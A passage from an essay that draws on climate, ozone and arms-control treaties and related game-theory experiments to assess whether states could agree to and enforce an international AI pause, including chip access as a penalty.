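A simpler way to attract members is to ask less of them. Suppose each member restrains by only half of what would be best for the members as a group. In the ten-country example, the stable coalition then has six members, each restraining by 3. Each member makes the same effort as in the three-country treaty, but members now get 17.5 instead of 11.5, and outsiders get 21.5 instead of 15.5. Harstad discusses research by Finus and Maus that concluded that "modesty may pay". *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* adds that such a loose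 coalition can start small and grow.

Modest treaties work in these models because every unit of restraint does some good. A smaller cut in emissions, for example, still prevents some warming. But if superintelligence becomes dangerous at a particular level of capability, a cap set above that level would not prevent the danger, though a treaty that only delayed reaching it might give researchers more time to work on safety.

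### Clauses and payments

Negotiators can also try to remove the option of free-riding, for example with a minimum-participation clause, which sets the ratifications a treaty needs before it takes effect. If the treaty in the example required all ten countries, each would choose between 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it, so all would join.

But suppose nine have ratified and the tenth refuses. The nine get 9.5 each if they respect the clause and 41.5 each if they drop it and go ahead. The tenth can expect them to go ahead, so it can hold out for 81.5. The clause deters free-riding only if the others would prefer no treaty to a treaty without the missing state. For an AI pause, that may well be true of the United States and China, since neither would want to stop while the other raced ahead. A clause naming both would therefore be believable and would protect each from pausing alone, but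 it wouldn't persuade a government that preferred to race.

Members could instead pay outsiders to join. When a fourth country joins the three-country treaty, it loses 1.5, but each of the three existing members gains 2.5. If each member paid it 0.5, the new member would break even and the others would still gain 2 each. But each original member would then have a reason to leave, because it would get 13.5 by staying and 15.5 by leaving.

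Payments make more sense when countries differ, because a country that gains little from a treaty may be able to cut emissions cheaply. Harstad cites work by Barrett in which a large coalition of very unequal countries can form only if some pay others. But he also cites a study by Hoel and Schneider in which payments increased emissions. Bargaining over the money can also break up a coalition. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) imagines three regions dividing a surplus of 300 by majority rule. They might start with 100 each, but two could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then make one of them a better offer, and the bargaining could continue without end.

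### Clubs with penalties

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, proposed a climate club that would make it expensive for countries to stay out. Members would each set a domestic carbon price of at least an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A tariff on all goods is crude, but its purpose is to recruit members. Nordhaus found that tariffs on the carbon content of imports did little to induce participation, partly because many emissions come from goods that countries hardly trade. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

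Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, using 2011 data on their output, emissions and trade. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, each with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent. He then searched for a coalition that no group of countries would want to change. This is a stricter test than Barrett's, in which countries decide one at a time.

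Without a tariff, no region joined at any target carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 3 per cent or more secured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5 per cent secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariffs, which added up to only a small penalty when few countries were left to impose them.

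The figures for the United States show how the incentive works. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff on non-members, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. The whole difference comes from trade, because joining would bring the United States $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on non-members and spare it a $15.6 billion loss from members' tariffs.

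The proposal's weakest assumption is that outsiders don't retaliate. In the model a tariff benefits the country that imposes it, because a large buyer can push down the price of what it imports. Outsiders could gain in the same way by putting tariffs on the club's exports. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to prohibit retaliation, but the countries most likely to retaliate would have to accept the amendment. When the United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, China raised its own tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A club could ignore retaliation from a small country, but not from China or the United States. The 2015 model also covers only a single period, though Nordhaus followed it in 2021 with a version that runs over time.

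Even so, the idea has some support outside the model. Nordhaus cites Barrett's review of existing treaties, which found few that made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have done alone. The successful ones included penalties outside the treaty's subject, such as the trade measures in the ozone treaty.

### Could access to chips be the penalty?

An AI treaty could withhold AI chips from countries that stay out, rather than restrict trade in general. The most advanced ones come from a short supply chain, with designers in the United States, factories mostly in Taiwan and essential machines from the Netherlands. If those governments allowed chip sales only to treaty members, other countries would have trouble building large data centres. Unlike a tariff, which leaves a country outside a climate club free to burn coal, this would also reduce the harm an outsider could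 do, because training frontier models requires chips.

This could be a strong incentive for most countries, since few have any prospect of making such chips themselves and many want AI for their economies. The MIRI draft relies partly on the same incentive.

China is a harder case because it already bears part of the penalty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. China would therefore have to be offered more chips for joining, rather than threatened. But the treaty is meant to control chips, and China could use any it received for a breakout if the treaty collapsed. Export controls also encourage China to develop its own chips, which weakens the penalty each year.

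Withholding chips costs the seller money as well, unlike the tariffs in Nordhaus's model. Nobody could easily use this penalty on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China could restrict rare earths instead, but that would be a trade war between the two countries whose agreement the treaty needs. Access to chips could bring in the rest of the world after the United States and China had agreed, but it would do much less to make those two agree.

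### Free-riding or assurance?

A treaty to pause AI needs penalties if each country would rather keep developing AI while the others pause, but it may not need them if each would rather pause as long as the others do. The two tables below show these cases for two countries. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff, the second is country B's, and higher is better.

A pause as a free-rider problem, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma:

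| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A pause as an assurance game:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the free-rider problem, state A does better by continuing to develop AI, whether or not state B pauses. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each state would break its promise.

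In the assurance game, A prefers to pause if B pauses, because it would rather have safety than a lead in a dangerous technology, but prefers to continue if B continues. Once both pause or both continue, neither gains by switching alone, so to reach the better outcome, where both pause, each needs only enough confidence that the other will pause. With these payoffs, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If pausing alone would be a disaster for A, worth −5 instead of 1, A would need to be at least 87.5 per cent sure that B will pause.

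*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes how the same could happen with the climate. Suppose warming past a certain point would be catastrophic, and the world can stay below it only if China and the United States both cut emissions. If either country is confident that enough others will act, it is in its own interest to act too, because its cuts will prevent the catastrophe. Barrett argued in 2013 that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

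Many supporters of an AI pause see superintelligence as a disaster that would leave no country with anything to gain by free-riding. This view can deter free-riding only if governments share it and have some idea of where the danger begins.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much it matters whether people know where the danger begins. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to play a game for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 in reserve, and could buy up to ten poker chips, which represented emissions cuts, at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions,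 but neither was binding.

Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one student had bought far less than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. When the students knew only that it would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached 150.

Uncertainty about the threshold itself sharply reduced cooperation. In another ten groups, the students knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. They bought 77 chips per group on average, compared with 151 when the threshold was known. All ten groups suffered the loss, as did all ten that were uncertain about both the threshold and the loss. The students proposed higher targets than before, 166 chips on average, but 82 per cent of those who were uncertain only about the threshold bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold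 was known, 98 per cent bought at least what they had pledged.

When the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, the last student's chips determine whether everyone loses €15, so that student gains by buying them. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The student who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The ten students together gain €2, so the group should buy the chip, but no individual has a reason to, and the uncertainty turns the assurance game back into a free-rider problem.

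By the same reasoning, cooperation should return if the range is narrow enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated the dividing line as about 15.8 chips, which is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, 15/(1 − 0.05). They tested five levels of uncertainty with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, a range of 10, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When it lay between 140 and 160, a range of 20, every group suffered the loss. The share of students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged was 80 per cent with the narrower range and 55 per cent with the wider one.

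Real governments negotiate repeatedly and learn more as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds. When groups knew that the threshold was $120, 90 per cent of them reached that sum, compared with 30 per cent when they knew only that the threshold was between zero and $240. Some groups given the wide range received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 hardly helped, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the share reaching $120 to 70 per cent. With only ten groups in each condition, this improvement could have been due to chance.

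A later experiment with 750 people suggests that knowing the threshold isn't always enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, gave each group of five people a total of 200 tokens. All groups succeeded when they knew they needed 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent did when they knew they needed 150. Uncertainty also did less damage when the requirement was modest. When people knew only that the threshold lay between 50 and 150, they contributed about as much as when they knew it was 100.

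Governments considering an AI pause know much less than the players in these games. The compute thresholds in proposed AI treaties differ by a factor of ten thousand. All the players knew that a threshold existed and that crossing it would cost them at least €10, or most of their money, whereas many officials doubt that AI poses any comparable danger. American and Chinese officials may doubt it to different degrees.

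Supporters of a pause can reply that the stakes are also much higher. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, people who stand to lose more are willing to cooperate under more uncertainty. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from about 16 chips to 158, and not knowing where the threshold lay between 100 and 200 would no longer give them a reason to free-ride. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its whole population might likewise pause without knowing exactly where the danger began, but only if it believed that its rival expected the same.

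## Why did the ozone treaty work when the climate treaties fell short?

The ozone and climate treaties show how governments behave, which an experiment with students buying poker chips can only suggest. They are useful to compare because the problems had much in common and the results were very different. Many countries release the gases that destroy ozone and the gases that warm the climate, both stay in the air for decades or longer, and no country could solve either problem alone. In both cases, governments started with a framework convention (a treaty that sets goals and institutions) and left binding limits to a later protocol. They have since almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy ozone, while greenhouse gas emissions remain at record levels.

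### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to the layer and release chlorine that destroys it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway did much the same, years before there was any treaty.

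The Vienna Convention of March 1985 obliged governments to cooperate on research and share data but set no limits on CFCs, because each side wanted limits that would mainly require the other to change. The United States and its allies proposed a ban on CFC sprays, which they largely had already. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have left its own producers plenty of room to grow. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s.

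The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. The protocol would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no country had to cut before most of the big users had joined. It entered into force in January 1989.

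Governments signed the ozone treaty without proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. About two weeks later, scientists announced the decisive measurements, taken from aircraft flown into the hole. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs.

Three features of the protocol explain how a promise by two dozen countries became a worldwide phase-out. The protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and its parties later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. These restrictions made it expensive to stay out and prevented leakage, in which production moves from countries with limits to countries without them. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by keeping to the limits. Taiwan did so to protect its exports, since it could not join a treaty open only to recognised states. South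 Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first because both expected to put refrigerators in many millions of homes. In 1990 the parties created a fund through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), rich countries could afford the payments because the benefits of ending production were so large compared with the costs, largely because there were substitutes.

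The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on any chemical it already covers, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. The change then binds every party without a new ratification. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. These later changes mattered more than the original bargain, because under the 1987 limits alone, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising well into this century.

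By the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) published *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 183 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and the phase-out is about 99 per cent complete. The ozone layer heals slowly, and a UN scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

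### Why the ozone treaty was a bargain

Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even at DuPont, CFCs brought in only a few per cent of sales. Makers of spray cans could switch to cheap propellants such as butane. Refrigerators needed new chemicals, and whether companies developed them depended on what they expected governments to do. DuPont largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. The new chemicals also sold for more than CFCs, so a ban enlarged the market for any company that could make them.

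In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. Sunstein argues that such calculations explain American enthusiasm for the treaty. Because the country would have gained by acting alone, it did not face a prisoners' dilemma over ozone.

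The EPA's projections suggest that the treaty mattered even though the United States, the most important country, would have acted without it. With no controls, the world would lose half of its ozone by 2100. If only the United States acted, the damage would come later, but the loss by 2100 would still be 49 per cent, because other countries' growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals would outweigh the American cuts. With the treaty, the loss would be about 1 per cent.

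These projections probably overstate the treaty's effect, since they assume that other governments would have done nothing as the ozone layer disappeared. The same is true of a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues, in which CFC use grew by 3 per cent a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Some countries would surely have acted before then, but later than they did under the treaty, and without its trade bans and fund they would have had little leverage over the rest.

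Daniel Magraw disputes Sunstein's explanation in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*. He doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough for the purpose and questions whether it moves governments. Barrett, as Sunstein acknowledges, gives more weight to enforcement and leakage. Sunstein's and Barrett's accounts are compatible, since high benefits can explain why the United States wanted a treaty, while the trade bans and payments can explain why countries with less to gain joined. General American or European attitudes to the environment explain much less. Orszag and Dinan note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals and later supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse.

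### Kyoto

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in 1992, aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Industrialised countries accepted a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States ratified the convention in 1992, but its emissions kept rising.

In 1995 the parties decided that the next agreement would set limits only for industrialised countries. They reasoned that these countries had caused most of the problem and could best afford to fix it. But in July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

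Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol five months later, on the terms the Senate had rejected. Industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The United States' target was 7 per cent. China and India ratified the protocol but had no targets. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol, citing the 95–0 vote.

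Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. By their estimate, the cost to the country was about 27 times the benefit. The EPA had expected the ozone treaty's benefits to be about 170 times its cost. Some economists think estimates like Nordhaus and Boyer's greatly understate the harm from warming. Sunstein doesn't take a side on that, and claims only that officials of both parties believed Kyoto was a bad deal.

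Fossil fuels were also much harder to replace than CFCs. Nearly every part of a modern economy used fossil fuels, and in 1997 solar power was many times more expensive than coal. Rich countries had paid poorer ones to give up CFCs, but the countries with the most to lose from warming were mostly poor and could not pay the large emitters to stop.

Kyoto also had a minimum-participation clause, under which it took effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of the industrialised group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia's target was to stay at its 1990 level of emissions. Its emissions had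 already fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed, so Russia did not have to make any cuts and received a large surplus of permits that it could sell.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. Its government said that buying enough credits to comply would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could declare it in breach. The penalty for missing a target was having to make up the shortfall, plus another 30 per cent, in the next period. This could work only on a country that stayed in the protocol and accepted a target for that period.

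If every country with a target had joined and stayed, the Kyoto Protocol would have covered 63 per cent of the world's 1990 emissions. By 2012 it covered about a fifth of the world's emissions at the time. The United States and Canada were outside the treaty, and emissions were growing fastest in countries that had never had targets.

Sunstein had expected widespread violations of the Kyoto Protocol, but Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in its first period had met their targets. Nine of them had emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with credits from elsewhere.

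Estimates of Kyoto's effect are much smaller. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) compared countries with and without targets and found that a target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. It did not reduce emissions from what the country consumed, because imports made up the difference. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared each country that had a target with a weighted mix of countries that had none, and found little evidence that Kyoto had reduced emissions at all. The ozone treaty may have done more for the climate than Kyoto did. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that phasing them out would, by 2010, prevent at least five times as much warming pollution each year as Kyoto aimed to.

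### Copenhagen and Paris

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to Kyoto with limits for all the large emitters, but they failed. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord, which set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited each country to announce its own target. A few governments objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

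A smaller group of mostly European countries accepted new Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020, but Japan and Russia did not. Countries took so long to ratify the amendment containing these targets that it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 made permanent the Copenhagen method of letting each government write its own pledge. Governments are legally required to submit a new pledge every five years and to report on their progress, but not to achieve what they pledged. A committee can review a government that fails to submit or report, but cannot punish it. These terms allowed President Obama to join without the Senate. The agreement entered into force in under a year, and almost every country joined.

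In theory, governments would see one another's pledges, gain confidence and raise their own. They have raised them, but not nearly enough. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the UN Environment Programme's latest annual report comparing pledges with the temperature goals. In the scenario with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to about 1.5°C by 2100. That requires cutting emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges, if fully met, would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

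Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the report summary that Desdemona Despair reposted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent research group Climate Action Tracker, projects 2.7°C and 2.6°C for the same two scenarios, and 1.9°C if governments also meet every longer-term target they have announced. It finds that progress has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with reversals in some countries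 cancelling out new policies in others.

### Has Paris changed anything?

Defenders of Paris compare the world with where it was heading in 2015. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) says that projected warming has fallen since governments adopted the agreement, when it was 3–3.5°C, and that solar and wind power have grown faster and become cheaper than anyone forecast. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean sources met all the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, and thinks emissions may be close to their peak. Kyoto placed heavy demands on a few countries and lost some of the most important ones. Paris requires little, but it has kept China and India in a system where they set targets and publish their progress.

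Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this Paris caused. Solar panels were becoming cheaper long before 2015, largely because Germany subsidised demand and China built enormous factories. China's construction boom slowed for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Changes in method explain some of the fall in projected warming, including a third of the improvement that UNEP reported in 2025. Almost every country joined Paris at about the same time, so researchers have no comparable group of non-members, as with the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

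The Paris Agreement probably deserves some credit. Governments that had to produce a plan every five years set up ministries, targets and laws that many would otherwise have put off, and investors took notice. But the drop of about half a degree in projected warming is an upper limit on the agreement's effect so far, and current policies still lead to warming well above its goal, which is to stay well below 2°C.

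The American record shows that the Paris Agreement can do little to keep a government from leaving once it changes its mind. The United States joined in 2016, left in 2020 and returned in 2021. It left again on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). It is the only country to have quit twice, as Schonhardt (2026) reports in *So long, Paris*.

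This time the United States is also leaving the 1992 framework convention. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' second notice, also titled *United States of America* (2026), so the country was still formally a party in early December 2026. It sent no official delegation to the November climate conference in Turkey. Democratic lawmakers and governors, whose party had just won Congress, attended anyway and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, because only its parties can belong to the agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need a new Senate vote.

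Climate Action Tracker estimates that the American exit directly adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming by 2100, because the American pledges would have prevented only that much.

### A carbon price for ships

Shipping should have been one of the easier parts of the problem. It produces around 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and a single UN agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), already regulates it. A port can inspect any ship that docks, so a ship's owner can't escape the rules by registering it in a country that rejects them.

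In April 2025 IMO members voted 63 to 16 to approve the Net-Zero Framework. It would have limited emissions from ships' fuel and charged owners who exceeded the limits, with the money going into a fund to help poorer countries. Formal adoption was due that October. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and the American government threatened trade penalties against countries that backed the plan, according to Gettysburg Connection (2026). Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

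They met again in London in early December 2026 but did not vote. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most members, including China, the European Union and Brazil, still supported the framework, but oil-producing countries strongly opposed it. Members instead approved an outline for a weaker measure, which leaves the size of the cuts open and would let shipowners comply by investing in clean projects that might earn them a profit. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that talks on a new text will resume in April 2027 and that rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. IMO head Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to carry out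 the rules.

In Nordhaus's climate club, members use tariffs to make outsiders join. Here the United States, the world's largest importer, threatened trade penalties to stop other countries from forming the club. The ozone treaty faced no such threat, because the United States was its main sponsor.

### An AI pause on the same conditions

Five conditions separate the two cases, and the table applies them to an AI pause.

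| Condition | Ozone | Climate | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors who must agree | A few producing countries and companies | Nearly every economy | The United States and China, then the chip-making countries |
| Substitutes | Good ones within years | Poor in 1997, much better now | Existing and specialised AI for many uses, none for keeping ahead of a rival |
| Cost of abstaining | Small | Large | Unknown, probably large |
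| Visibility of the harm | Measured from 1985 | Gradual, now obvious | Mostly in the future and disputed |
| Leverage over outsiders | Trade bans | Little | Chips: strong against most countries, weak against the two that matter most |

Of the conditions that helped the ozone treaty, AI best meets the small number of actors. A handful of companies in two countries train most of the leading models, which makes the industry at least as concentrated as CFC production was. But those companies have far more to lose than CFC producers did. DuPont could stop making CFCs, sell the replacements and remain a chemical company. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build more capable models, so a pause would halt their main activity.

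Under a pause treaty, companies and governments could keep using the models they already have and build specialised systems for tasks such as designing drugs. For a hospital or a bank, these may be nearly as good as the next general-purpose model. They would not be enough for a military commander who fears that the other side will have something better. CFCs did not raise this problem, because nobody wanted them in order to have more than a rival.

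The harm avoided by restricting AI could outweigh the cost of forgoing the technology, as with Montreal, or fall short of it, as with Kyoto. The result depends on how much a treaty would reduce the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. American agencies often value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A treaty that reduced the risk of losing all of them by one percentage point would therefore be worth $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. If it reduced the risk by only one in a million, it would be worth $3.4 billion, less than the cost of a single large AI data centre.

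Even an official who accepted the higher figure might not act alone. The United States could gain from cutting its own CFCs whatever others did, and it had started cutting them nine years before Montreal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In this respect AI resembles climate more than ozone, and it lacks what ozone had, a leading country willing to go first and bring the others along.

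The ozone negotiators also had Antarctic measurements to show officials who doubted the damage, and within a year of the signing the largest producer of the chemicals had stopped disputing them. Climate scientists have had such measurements for decades without the same effect, so visible harm is clearly not enough when giving up its cause is expensive. But the measurements did help governments tighten the ozone limits, from a cut of one half to a complete phase-out in three years. An AI pause treaty could likewise start with modest limits that the parties tighten by vote as evidence of danger appears. The ozone layer could survive a few years of weak limits, but if the people who most want a pause are right about superintelligence, the evidence that would persuade everyone else may come too late to act on.

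## When have states agreed to give up a weapon or a technology?

Rivalry drives the demand for weapons, so agreements to limit or abolish them are closer precedents for an AI pause than the ozone treaty is. One of the closest precedents is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control while only the United States had the bomb, but it never became a treaty.

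### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a group of State Department consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections would not be enough, so their report, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the agency. The agency would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have a large head start on building bombs if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A, in the *AI 2040* scenario, deals with the same danger by having the shared data centres destroyed.

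President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch made it harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each state would punish violations under its own laws.

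In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, had pointed out that Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages before the United States decided whether to continue with the agreement. Those advantages were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium supplies. Any agreement that proceeds in stages can have this problem, since each side wants the other to go first. MIRI's draft AI agreement reduces the problem by requiring all parties to declare their chip clusters within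 the same 120 days.

A fairer sequence probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946, after the Americans criticised the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, he approved adding a call for inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway, who draws on cables from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, thinks Stalin could do so without believing an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to follow its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

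American support was weak too. Many officials believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon, so they saw little reason to give up their monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity, might have saved it. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

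The American and Soviet governments had both seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but they still didn't agree to restrict it. The United States trusted its lead, and the Soviet Union thought it could catch up. American and Chinese officials could easily think the same about AI.

### Fewer battleships

The great naval powers had been more successful in 1922, when they limited a weapon that all of them already had. The Washington Naval Treaty fixed the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy also joined, and each got about a third of the American figure. The conference left out Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had already disarmed.

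Battleships were useful, but they were very expensive, and voters were tired of war. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 followed a political direction the main powers had already taken. In 1919, for instance, Britain had told its armed forces to plan their budgets on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Costlow argues more generally that arms control can't usually make states want restraint if they don't want it already.

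Japan objected to receiving the smallest share of the three but accepted it. American codebreakers were reading Japanese cables during the conference and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent of the American tonnage. But Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also recognised that limits would make the American fleet less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without limits, the United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three. The powers also promised not to fortify new bases in the Pacific, and the historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), thinks that this left Japan in unchallengeable control of East Asian waters. A weaker country may accept an unequal limit if it expects to fall further behind without one, or if it gets something else it wants.

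The treaty had no inspectors, so governments relied on naval attachés, published plans and the difficulty of hiding a battleship. These were good enough for counting ships, but less so for checking their weight. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the permitted weight.

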